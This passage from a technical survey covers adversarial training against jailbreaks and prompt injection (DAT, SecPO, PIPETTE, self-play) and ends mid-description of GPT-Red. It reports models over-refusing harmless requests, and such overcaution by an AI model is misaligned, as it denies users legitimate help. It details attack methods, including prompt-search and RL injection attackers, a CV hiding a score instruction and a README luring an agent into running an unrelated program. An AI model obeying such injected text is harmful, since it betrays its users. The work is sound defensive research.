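Adversarial training can fail because its attack misses the most damaging small change to a request, or because the training data lacks whole types of request. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods worked on the first problem but left the second. Models that withstood optimised suffixes still complied when someone put a harmful request in the past tense or translated it.

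Their method, *distributional adversarial training* (DAT), generates the missing requests with a *diffusion language model*. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it predicts an answer from a prompt. A diffusion language model can fill in any missing part of a text, including the prompt that might have led to a given answer. DAT works as follows:

1. Take the start of a harmful answer and have the diffusion model fill in 1,000 possible prompts.
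2. Try them on the model to be defended, and keep the 16 that produce the most harmful answers.
3. Train on these prompts with CAT's embedding attack, limited to a set number of steps instead of a fixed ε.

With 100 harmful behaviours, this gave 1,600 training prompts. Hu and colleagues tested the models on 100 requests from another collection. In the next table, "repeated" means asking the plain question 1,000 times, *best-of-N* means trying 1,000 random variations of it, with scrambled words or odd capitals, and *inpainting* means trying 1,024 prompts from a diffusion model. The figures are for Llama 3 8B, and the last column includes every request on which at least one attack succeeded.

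| Training | GCG | PAIR | Repeated | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 33% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT-GCG | 4% | 3% | 1% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts, no embedding attack | 20% | 13% | 4% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 2% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

DAT's any-attack rate was less than half that of MixAT-GCG. The difference was larger on Qwen2.5 14B, where DAT's rate was 18% and MixAT-GCG's was 75%. Without an embedding attack, the new prompts protected the model against inpainting but left it open to best-of-N, so they don't replace the embedding attack.

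Nearly all of DAT's advantage is against inpainting, the method that also produced its training prompts. Against the other four attacks on Llama 3, MixAT-GCG did about as well as DAT or slightly better. The inpainting result still exposes a weakness in the earlier methods, but it doesn't show how DAT would handle an unfamiliar attack.

The choice of prompts mattered more than their number. In a separate comparison that held helpfulness equal, training on the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour stopped inpainting on 78% of requests. Training on the 16 least effective prompts stopped it on 39%, less than training on a single effective prompt did (46%).

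### Giving more weight to hard examples

*WARDEN*, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in May 2026, keeps the attack and changes how training averages the losses. CAT gives every attacked prompt the same weight. WARDEN looks for the weights that make the average loss highest, as long as they stay within a set distance of equal weights. In practice, training minimises

$$(\lambda+\kappa)\,\log\Big(\tfrac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big)$$

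where $L_i$ is the loss on prompt $i$, κ is a small constant for stability, and λ controls how strongly the hard prompts count. Suppose four prompts have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. Equal weighting gives the last prompt 25% of the influence on the update. With λ + κ = 10 it gets 33%, and with λ + κ = 2 it gets 71%. One version of WARDEN learns λ along with the model, and another recalculates it at every step.

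WARDEN helped most where the original method left many weaknesses. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) across plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, using the better WARDEN version in each case. The last two columns give scores on 40 harmless requests.

| Model and method | ASR | With WARDEN | Harmless score | With WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, CAPO | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
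| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 10.0% | 5.6% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | 3.1% | 1.3% | 90.0% | 100% |

The smaller gains are uncertain, partly because each attack covered only 40 harmful behaviours. On Llama 3 8B, a published CAT model had an average ASR of 1.25%, while a CAT model that Zhang and colleagues trained with public code had 6.25%. That difference is larger than the CAT gain in the table. WARDEN only reweights the examples that the training attack finds, so it can't add missing types of attack.

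### Robustness through refusing too much

A model can score well on jailbreak tests by refusing almost everything, so a low attack success rate means little without a measure of how often the model refuses harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused to tell a story when they phrased the request as a command. It answered when they asked politely, and it also answered some harmful requests when they were phrased politely. The harmful requests in common training sets are mostly short commands, so the model had apparently learned to react to the phrasing. CAT and CAPO models refused far fewer harmless commands.

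Standard knowledge tests had hidden this problem. Testers normally run them without the *chat template*, the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, but use the template for jailbreak tests. A model can therefore refuse most requests in a conversation and still do well on the knowledge test.

Later methods also made models answer fewer harmless questions. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to shoot a goal in football. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DAT, the share of these questions it answered fell from 66.0% to 46.4%, while its score on MMLU, a knowledge test, stayed at about 64%. CAT and MixAT-GCG lowered the share just as much, so DAT's diffusion prompts were probably not the cause. With milder DAT settings, the model could answer nearly as many of these questions as it did before training and still match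 the earlier methods' robustness to inpainting.

With WARDEN, Zephyr's average attack success rate (ASR) fell by 10.5 points, but its score on simple harmless requests fell by 50. This result is the clearest warning against testing only for jailbreaks, because a developer who did so would have chosen the worse chatbot.

### Does the training need an attack at all?

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that did nearly as well without any jailbreaks in its training data. It leaves the model's weights unchanged. Instead, it selects 20% of the model's *attention heads*, the components that carry information between tokens, and learns when to strengthen or weaken their output by up to a factor of five. Training used 30 prompts, half of them harmful, and took about a minute on average.

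The next table shows averages for five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters under nine kinds of attack. The training sets differ only in their 15 harmful prompts. The row for no defence shows the models' original behaviour.

| Harmful training prompts | Attacks rejected | Ordinary requests answered | XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% |
| Plain requests | 96.4% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
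| GCG prompts | 97.2% | 98.0% | 11.4% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 98.3% | 97.0% | 11.1% |
| Equal mix of all three | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |

Adding jailbreaks to the training data improved the rejection rate by less than two points, though some individual differences were larger. After training on plain requests alone, OpenChat rejected 85.1% of human-written jailbreaks, and adding jailbreaks of that kind to the training data raised this to 95.7%.

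The attackers in this test didn't adapt to the defence. Obidov and colleagues also ran GCG and PAIR directly against models defended with plain requests alone. These models rejected 85.2% of the adaptive attacks on average, compared with 59.2% without the defence, so about one in seven still succeeded.

This seems to conflict with the Gemma experiment, in which CAPO without an attack did not make the model more robust. The reason may be that the two methods change a model in different ways, though neither experiment tests this explanation. CAPO adjusts weights throughout the network, and a model that already refuses plain requests may have little to learn from more training on them. AttentionSwitch can only turn existing components up or down, so it may strengthen a refusal mechanism the model already has.

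AttentionSwitch weakens any claim that a low ASR must come from the training attack. It doesn't prove that embedding attacks are unnecessary, since Obidov and colleagues didn't compare it with CAT or the methods that followed. To measure what the attack contributes, a developer would have to train the same model with and without it, run adaptive attacks on both versions, and compare them at the same rate of refusing harmless requests.

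## Which attacks best train an agent to resist prompt injection?

The agents that resist prompt injection best have trained on attacks that another language model kept improving, not on fixed templates. But a high success rate doesn't make an attack good for training, because an attacker can succeed on many tasks with the same trick. An agent's resistance also depends on how it learns from each attack.

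A chatbot can refuse a jailbreak, but an agent facing a prompt injection has to ignore the planted instruction and still finish the user's task, often with information from the same email or web page. In one test task, a user asks an agent to check the rating of the shoes bought that day and replace them if it is below 4.0. The agent must read the shop's data, find a rating of 3.2 and act on it. If an attacker has added a line there about buying something else, it must ignore that line. An agent that stops work at every suspicious sentence blocks the attack but leaves the task unfinished.

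Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't solve prompt injection, because the injected task can look harmless. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to print "10". If the employer uses the model to rate CVs from 1 to 10 and it follows the instruction, the applicant gets the top score.

### Training on fixed templates

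StruQ adapts a defense from database security, where programs send commands and data separately to prevent injected commands. It marks the developer's instruction and the outside data with reserved tokens, and a filter deletes those tokens from the data so that an attacker can't imitate them. The model then trains on examples whose data contains an extra instruction, and it learns to ignore that instruction.

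Hand-written attacks on StruQ models succeeded less than 2% of the time. Automated attacks not used in StruQ's training succeeded more often. On a Llama model, StruQ reduced the success rate of TAP, in which a language model explores branching rewrites of an injection, from 97% to 9%. GCG, the gradient-guided token search, still succeeded 58% of the time.

In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argued that StruQ's training showed the model good responses but never bad ones. In a classifier with few classes, raising the probability of the right answer makes the wrong ones unlikely. But a language model has so many possible responses that a good one and a bad one can both become more likely. SecAlign therefore trains the model to prefer the response to the user's instruction over the response to the injected one.

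SecAlign trained against only two simple kinds of injection. One puts a new instruction straight into the data, and the other puts a fake answer before the instruction so that the user's task seems finished. After this training, hand-written attacks succeeded 0% of the time, and optimised attacks, including GCG, mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time.

*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) made the training pairs easier to produce. It inserts an instruction from another example randomly at the beginning or end of the data. The original model writes the responses to both the clean input and the injected task, so nobody has to label anything.

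These defences look much weaker when the attacker adapts. On SEP, a test with instructions planted in data, a Meta-SecAlign version of Llama 3.1 8B followed the injection in 1.8% of cases when the attacker tried six fixed templates. Chen and colleagues then ran a genetic search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising injections, and the search succeeded in 89.1% of cases within 800 tries.

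Other defences also stop fixed attacks better than adaptive ones. In *AutoDojo* (2026), PIGuard, a classifier that screens data for injections, blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini, but 28.0% of adaptive attacks succeeded. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), template attacks never succeeded against the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign, but an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 21.88% of the time.

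### Searching for stronger injections

*SecPO*, published in October 2026, aims to fix two weaknesses of Meta-SecAlign, its training attacks and its loss. Chen and colleagues considered three kinds of stronger attack. One, reinforcement learning, would require training an attacker model alongside the defender, which they judged almost infeasible outside the largest AI companies. Another, gradient-based token search, takes about one GPU-minute per example even in its fastest versions, or roughly 320 GPU-hours for their 19,157 training examples.

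They chose a search based on PAIR, the prompt-rewriting attack, because commercial services can handle many of its requests at once. For each training example, the search works as follows:

1. Write eight injections from different templates, such as claims of authority, false urgency and role play.
2. Run the current model on each one. A judge model scores from 1 to 10 how far the response follows the injection, and suggests improvements.
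3. Have the attacker model rewrite the injections in light of the scores and suggestions, and test them again, for 30 rounds of tests in total.
4. Train on the best of the 240 attempts, even if it failed.

In one example, the user asked for a program to find prime numbers. The search produced an injection that repeated this request and then presented an unrelated task (making an anagram of "fire") as a required final check.

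Training Llama 3.1 8B took 18 hours on 16 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours. That excludes the computation used to run the commercial models, so the total saving over a gradient-based search may be modest.

Chen and colleagues also tried attacking the embeddings, which is faster and had worked against jailbreaks. They added ten adjustable vectors to each injection and took five or ten gradient steps to make the hijacked response more likely. None of the six versions improved on plain templates. Fixed attacks succeeded in 2.2% to 7.0% of cases, compared with 1.8% after template training. One of the two versions that reached 2.2% scored 25.9% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 46.5% for the undefended model.

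This comparison favours the templates because the fixed attacks in the test resemble them. It doesn't show whether training on embedding attacks would have helped against an adaptive attacker.

### Comparing the model with a better reference

Meta-SecAlign uses a loss called *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). Let $y_w$ be the response to the user's task, $y_l$ the response to the injected task, and $p_0$ the original model. For an injected input $x_{\text{inj}}$, the loss is

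$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{p_\theta(y_l\mid x_{\text{inj}})}-\log\frac{p_0(y_w\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{p_0(y_l\mid x_{\text{inj}})}\right]\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function and β a constant. The loss falls as the trained model prefers $y_w$ more strongly than the original model did. But the original model is easy to hijack, so even a small preference for the right response can count as great progress.

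SecPO's only change is in the last fraction, where it gives the original model the input without the injection. The standard of comparison is then how that model behaves when nobody attacks it.

For example, suppose the original model is 100 times as likely to give the hijacked response as the right one when the input contains the injection, and 1,000 times as likely to give the right one when it doesn't. Halfway through training, the new model is 10 times as likely to give the right response with the injection present. DPO compares this ratio with the original model's ratio with the injection, so it has improved by a factor of 1,000. SecPO compares it with the original model's ratio without the injection, so it still falls short by a factor of 100. With β = 0.1, this example gets about 1.8 times as much weight in the SecPO update as in the DPO update.

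The table shows the separate effects of the two changes on SEP. TAP and the genetic search had up to 800 tries per case. *PISmith* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a new attacker model against each defended model, and had ten tries per case in the test.

| Model and training | Genetic search | TAP | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, templates and DPO | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
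| Llama 3.1 8B, searched attacks and DPO | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, searched attacks and SecPO | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, templates and DPO | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, stored attacks and DPO | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, stored attacks and SecPO | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

On Llama, stronger training attacks brought the larger improvement, and the new loss then more than halved the remaining attack success rate. The table doesn't show how well the new loss would work if training used only template attacks. The new loss didn't help against every attack. With searched attacks in training, it lowered GCG's success rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but the rate for a simpler attack that uses fake delimiters rose from 9.7% to 10.6%.

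### Reusing stored attacks

Chen and colleagues saved the injections from the Llama run and used them to train the larger Qwen model, without any new search. This took seven hours on eight GPUs. With DPO, training on the stored attacks protected Qwen against the genetic search much less than training with live search had protected Llama. With the SecPO loss, the two models ended up almost equally robust.

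The stored attacks also improved a different training method. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) argue in *SecOPD* that DPO can't teach a model which tokens were unsafe because it judges a whole response at once. In their method, the model responds to an injected input, and the original model scores each token of the response as if the injection weren't there. PISmith succeeded against their Qwen model only 9.0% of the time.

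The genetic search succeeded in 86.7% of cases when Chen and colleagues used it to attack the same model. Replacing the training injections with the ones they had stored lowered the search's success rate to 34.4% and PISmith's to 0.4%. A better loss had not made up for weak training attacks, and a test with PISmith alone would not have revealed the problem.

SecPO's robustness extended to agents, although the training examples involved no tools. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks that use tools such as email and travel booking, the genetic search hijacked Meta-SecAlign's Qwen model in 78.8% of cases and SecPO's in 8.8%. SecPO's rate is based on 7 of 80 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 17%. The average cost of a successful attack was $5.92 against Meta-SecAlign's model and $34.90 against SecPO's.

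Many of the remaining attacks disguised the injected task as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, a user asked an agent to repair a software environment. A README file contained a claim that the tests would pass only if the agent also wrote and ran an unrelated program. The agent repaired the environment and also wrote and ran the program.

### An attacker with one good trick

PISmith and an earlier method, RL-Hammer (2025), train a model to write injections. For each task, the attacker model writes a group of candidates, and each candidate earns a reward of 1 if it hijacks the agent and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes candidates with above-average rewards for their group more likely. If one of six succeeds, its reward is 2.2 standard deviations above the average, so training strongly reinforces it. If all six fail, their rewards are equal, so the attacker learns nothing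 from that group.

PISmith encourages varied wording and adjusts how much each result counts to overcome this, but it can still get stuck. *RAISED* (2026) reports that PISmith's reward stayed at zero for most combinations of model and defence, and cautions that a failed attack run is not evidence of robustness. PISmith's low success rates against SecPO are therefore not enough to show that SecPO is robust, but results from the genetic search and TAP support that conclusion.

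In *PIPETTE* (November 2026), He, Wang and colleagues tested whether a more successful attacker also produces better training data. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith against undefended agents on 560 training tasks and kept every injection that worked. They then trained defenders on each collection in two ways. In imitation training, the agent learns to repeat the steps it took when there was no injection. In reinforcement learning, it earns a reward only if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the injected one.

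The defenders were tested with TAP, the genetic search and ChatInject, which imitates the markers of the chat format. The table gives the worst-case rate, the highest success rate among these three attacks. The last column is for PIPETTE's own attacker.

| Agent and measure | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, training tasks broken | 33.39% | 68.75% | 70.54% |
| Qwen3-4B, worst case after reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
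| Qwen3-4B, worst case after imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, training tasks broken | 25.18% | 27.32% | 41.07% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, worst case after reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, worst case after imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's attacks succeeded on twice as many of Qwen's training tasks as RL-Hammer's, but reinforcement learning on PISmith's injections produced a much weaker defender. PISmith's data also did worse in both Llama settings. It did better only in imitation training on Qwen.

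The test used 40 tasks, so each one counts for 2.5 points. The large gap on Qwen is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and the other three gaps are one or two tasks each. This is weak evidence that training against a more successful attacker produces a worse defender, but it does show that a higher attack success rate doesn't guarantee a better one.

The 40 tasks weren't typical, either. Because the searches are slow, He and colleagues picked tasks on which fixed attacks had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B. The results come from a stress test on vulnerable tasks, so they don't estimate how often attacks would succeed across the whole benchmark.

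### Mode collapse

He et al. attribute PISmith's poor training data partly to *mode collapse*, in which the attacker model settles on a few strategies and repeats them. The attacker earns the same reward for the hundredth use of a strategy as for the first, so training does little to encourage new ones.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI had measured this problem two years earlier in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They trained an attacker to get unsafe answers from GPT-4 Turbo, rewarding success and penalizing length. The attacker succeeded 96% of the time but wrote nearly identical attacks, which scored 0.02 on a diversity measure based on the distance between embeddings. A model that simply received an example attack in its prompt scored 0.24 but succeeded only 1% of the time.

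Beutel and colleagues wanted attacks that were both successful and varied, so they had a language model write many different goals, each with its own test of success. The attacker then made several attempts at each goal and received a higher reward for attacks whose style differed from its earlier ones. To measure style, they removed the part of each attack's embedding that reflected the goal. This attacker succeeded 79% of the time, and its style diversity was 0.48, compared with 0.05 for the simple version. For prompt injections, the method succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for prompting with an example. They didn't train a defender on the attacks, so their results don't show how much the variety would help one.

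Rewarding an attacker for varied wording may not make it vary its strategy. RL-Hammer's attacker earned such rewards by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text while keeping the same strategy. PISmith reduces its encouragement of varied wording once attacks start to succeed, which is when the attacker gains most from repeating itself.

### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE instead tries to measure whether an injection works in a new way:

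1. A language model describes how each successful injection diverts the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers.
2. An algorithm converts the descriptions to embeddings and finds 32 basic strategies that can be combined to approximate them.
3. For a new injection, another language model rates how fully the most relevant basic strategies explain it. The rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the *explainability score*.

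One basic strategy is to tell the agent that the user's task is finished and reset its instructions. Another is to present the injected task as an item on a to-do list.

A successful injection earns an extra reward of one minus its explainability score. An injection that known strategies explain completely earns nothing extra, while one with a score of 0.25 earns an extra 0.75. A failed injection gets no extra reward, however original it is. PIPETTE updates the list of strategies every 25 training steps and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't earn extra reward by returning to an earlier one.

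To test for mode collapse, He and colleagues checked how well the strategies from each collection explained ChatInject attacks, which none of the attackers had seen. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 and PISmith's stagnated or declined, while PIPETTE's rose to about 0.60. On Llama, PIPETTE's score reached 0.77, compared with about 0.35 for RL-Hammer.

PIPETTE's injections also produced the most robust defender in all four settings. This fits the idea that variety helps, but PIPETTE's attacker broke the most tasks and collected the most injections, so the comparison can't show how much variety itself contributed. Nobody has checked the explainability score against human judgement.

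### Strength and variety

SecPO's results favour training against stronger attacks, while PIPETTE's show that a more successful attacker can be a poor one to train against. These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of strength. SecPO searches harder for an injection that works on each example. PISmith's 68.75% is the share of tasks it broke at least once, which can be high even if every success uses the same trick.

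The two projects also attack different targets. SecPO attacks the current version of the defender. Once the defender learns to resist a trick, that trick scores badly and the search has to find something else. PIPETTE and the two methods it compares attack a frozen copy of the original agent, on which an old trick keeps working. A separate reward for variety is therefore more important when the target is frozen.

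SecPO's search had other sources of variety, such as its eight starting templates and its instruction to propose diverse injections. Some of the gain that Chen and colleagues attribute to attack strength may come from this variety. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train defenders on collections of attacks that are equally large and equally successful, and differ only in the number of strategies.

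The attack success rates from the two projects aren't comparable. Chen and colleagues reported a rate of 89.1% against Meta-SecAlign's Llama model, but a genetic search by He and colleagues succeeded on only 12.5% of tasks. That search used agent tasks, a small attacker model and 248 tries, and it succeeded on only 17.5% of tasks even against the undefended Llama. PIPETTE's lower rates therefore don't show that it is more robust than SecPO.

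### Usefulness before and after training

SecPO made the models more robust, and they still performed about as well on ordinary tasks. Across six tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, Llama's average score rose from 46.9% to 47.5% after training, and Qwen's from 88.9% to 89.1%. Qwen also completed 90.7% of AgentDojo tasks when there was no attack, up from 89.7%.

The defenders in PIPETTE's comparison lost more task performance. The table gives the share of 97 AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed when there was no attack.

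| Training | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.86% | 40.21% |
| Imitation, RL-Hammer's injections | 49.48% | 15.46% |
| Imitation, PISmith's injections | 53.61% | 16.49% |
| Imitation, PIPETTE's injections | 58.76% | 29.90% |
| Reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer's injections | 54.64% | 29.90% |
| Reinforcement learning, PISmith's injections | 60.82% | 25.77% |
| Reinforcement learning, PIPETTE's injections | 59.79% | 35.05% |
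| PIPETTE's full method | 64.95% | 41.24% |

Imitation training gave lower attack success rates than reinforcement learning, but it usually hurt performance on ordinary tasks more. Some of its apparent robustness may come from reduced capability, since an agent that can't finish the user's task may also be unable to finish the attacker's.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has a different weakness: an agent that ignores the injection but gives up early earns zero, just like one that obeys the attacker. PIPETTE's full method gives more precise feedback. It rewards the agent for checking whether new data contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It also gives more reward to tokens that would be more likely if the agent had been told to ignore the injection than if it had been told to follow it.

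On Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning without these additions lowered ChatInject's success rate from 46.19% to 3.57%, and the full method lowered it to 1.43%. The additions had a larger effect on the share of user tasks completed under this attack, which rose from 45.48% to 58.10%. But on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the share of user tasks completed during the genetic search's attacks fell from 97.5% to 90% with the full method, which cut those attacks' success rate from 70% to 5%.

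Commercial models also differ in how they balance resisting attacks with completing users' tasks. On DTaP, a large collection of agent tasks with planted instructions, Chen and colleagues found that attacks on Claude Opus 5.0 succeeded 2.2% of the time and that it completed 58.2% of the users' tasks. Attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded 20.8% of the time, and it completed 71.2% of the tasks. For SecPO's Qwen model, the attack success rate was 7.6% and the completion rate was 74.5%. On AgentDyn, another set of agent tasks, Opus completed 70.0% of tasks even without an attack, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5. Excessive refusals were a major reason for Opus's lower rate.

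## Should the attacker learn alongside the model?

Training against a learning attacker usually makes a model more robust than training on fixed attacks, but the gain is often modest. New attackers can still find weaknesses. In the board game Go, they beat a program that had been through nine rounds of attack and repair.

A developer can supply attacks to a training run in three ways. Storing them takes the least compute, but stored attacks can't adapt to what the defender learns. He and colleagues used stored attacks for all their defenders, and Chen and colleagues used them for their larger model.

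Rerunning a fixed algorithm, such as PGD or SecPO's prompt search, on the current model keeps the attacks up to date, but the algorithm doesn't get better at finding attacks as training proceeds.

An attacker model that is also being trained can apply what worked on one task to the next, so it may find attacks that a fixed search would miss in the same number of tries. But the developer has to train a second model and keep it from repeating the same kind of attack.

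### A game between two models

In *self-play*, the attacker and the defender both learn from playing against each other. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe this as a two-player game. The attacker $\pi_A$ writes a prompt $a$, the defender $\pi_D$ writes a response $d$, and a reward model gives the pair a score $r$ between −1 and 1. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it:

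$$\min_{\pi_A}\,\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(a,d)\big]$$

This zero-sum game is at a *Nash equilibrium* when neither player could do better by changing its strategy alone.

Liu and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium, the defender's response to every possible prompt scores at least zero, which counts as safe. They assume that a refusal scores zero, because it is harmless but unhelpful. To see why, suppose the defender's response to some prompt scored −0.5. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so at equilibrium the average score would be −0.5 or lower. But the defender could do better by refusing everything, so this wouldn't be an equilibrium.

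The theorem doesn't guarantee a useful model. Suppose no response to a harmful request can score above zero. Then an attacker that sends only harmful requests and a defender that refuses everything are in equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing. The theorem also relies on the reward model to detect harm, so a harmful response that the reward model misses counts as safe. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training may never reach an equilibrium.

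### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues' method, *Self-RedTeam*, uses a single language model as both attacker and defender:

1. Start with a plain prompt, which is harmful half of the time.
2. In the attacker's role, the model rewrites it. A harmful prompt should look innocent, and a harmless one should look suspicious.
3. In the defender's role, the model answers the new prompt without seeing the attacker's private reasoning.
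4. A separate classifier judges whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether it was a refusal.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model on both roles.

The defender gains or loses reward separately for whether its answer is harmless and whether it was right to refuse or answer. If each part is worth 1 point, the defender earns 2 points for refusing a harmful prompt and loses 2 for giving a harmful answer to it. On a harmless prompt, it earns 2 points for a harmless answer but 0 for a refusal, so refusing everything is no longer the best strategy. The attacker is rewarded for the opposite outcomes. It also loses reward if its rewrite changes whether the prompt is harmful.

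The table compares Qwen2.5 14B models trained with self-play and with ordinary safety training on fixed prompts. Both methods also included training on ordinary conversations. The first three columns give attack success rates (ASR) on stored jailbreaks, and the win rate is for ordinary requests.

| Training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
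| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
| Fixed prompts | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
| Self-play | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 96.3% | 38.1% |

Self-play did best on WildJailbreak, but WildJailbreak also supplied the plain prompts for training. On DAN, a set of human-written jailbreaks, self-play did no better than training on fixed prompts. The improvement didn't come from refusing more harmless questions. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the two methods took about the same total time.

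Attacks that adapted to the model were harder to stop. Self-play reduced the success rate of PAIR, the prompt-rewriting attack, from 21.8% to 10.8% on the same Qwen model. The success rate of X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%. Self-RedTeam had practised only on single prompts, so its robustness again carried over poorly to a different kind of attack.

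Self-play also produced more varied attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% in self-play. But training against a changing defender doesn't always keep attacks varied. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues alternated between updating the attacker and the defender, using a different reinforcement-learning method, and the attacker's diversity tended to collapse during training.

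### Cycling and forgetting

Training can cycle even when the attacker varies its attacks. Suppose an attacker can use two attacks, A and B. It uses A until the defender resists it, then switches to B. If the training data now contains only B, the defender may lose its resistance to A, and the attacker can switch back. Both models can keep learning this way without the defender ever resisting both attacks at once.

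The usual remedy is to keep a population of earlier opponents. If some of the training attacks still come from the attacker that used A, the defender has to keep resisting A. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (2025) introduced ARLAS, which trains an agent and an injection attacker together in simulated web and tool tasks. The agent faces every earlier saved copy of the attacker.

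A developer can also keep the old attacks instead of the old attackers. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) stores injections and reruns the current agent on them to see which still work. Its attacker earns a reward only if the agent completes the task without the injection but fails with it. Otherwise, the attacker could get credit for tasks the agent would have failed anyway.

Earlier defenders can be worth keeping too, because an attacker that faces only the latest one may forget how to exploit other weaknesses. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) kept earlier copies of both the attacker and the defender. Their attacker can make several injection attempts during one task and see how the agent responded to each earlier one. This feedback raised its success rate against an untrained agent from 29.6% to 38.8%.

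The attacker receives a reward of 1 for hijacking the agent and at most 0.05 otherwise. The agent receives 1 for finishing the task safely, −0.2 for resisting the attack without finishing, and −1 for being hijacked. The game isn't zero-sum, because an agent that resists without finishing loses reward without any benefit to the attacker.

The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B. A task counts as safely completed if the agent finished it under attack without carrying out the injected instruction.

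| Training of the agent | ASR | Safely completed | Completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% | 77.9% |
| Fixed templates | 31.0% | 46.7% | 75.6% |
| Learning attacker, current opponents only | 28.1% | 52.9% | 80.0% |
| Learning attacker, with earlier opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% | 79.2% |
| The same, then demonstrations | 0.2% | 76.2% | 80.5% |

Making the attacker learn lowered the attack success rate by 3 points compared with fixed templates, and adding earlier opponents lowered it by another 2. Zhang and colleagues averaged three evaluations of the same trained models, so the averages don't show how much results would vary between training runs, and a 2-point gap could be due to chance.

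### Using the trained attackers to make demonstrations

The much larger improvement in the last row came from imitation. Zhang and colleagues had their trained attackers try to hijack two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They then trained the agent to copy runs in which the stronger model finished the task safely, along with some successful runs that contained no injection.

They then tested how much of the gain came from the stronger models and how much from the learning attackers. The table gives the ASR after imitation, with the same teachers and the same amount of data throughout.

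| Agent before imitation | Demonstrations under fixed attacks | Demonstrations under trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Trained with a learning attacker | 9.0% | 0.25% |

Copying stronger models under fixed attacks brought the original agent down to 15.0%, compared with 25.8% for reinforcement learning against evolving attackers. But the trained attackers made the demonstrations considerably more useful, and the agent that had already trained against them started from a better position. A developer without access to stronger models couldn't use this method.

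The final 0.25% is a favourable figure because the attacker in this test used the same underlying model as the agent. Zhang and colleagues also let an attacker continue learning against the finished agent, and its success rate never exceeded 0.59%. The agent did worse on AgentLAB, a separate test in which an unfamiliar attacker, GPT-5.4, wrote the adaptive attacks. These succeeded 37.4% of the time against the original agent and 15.8% after reinforcement learning. The demonstrations, which had almost eliminated successful attacks by the familiar attacker, only lowered the rate to 14.1%.

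### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI has used self-play on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, report that training GPT-Red took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model. The attacker started from GPT-5.5 and practised as follows:

1. The training system chooses a task, a defender, and a place where the attacker may write, such as one tool response or a local file.
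2. It gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to leak a password.
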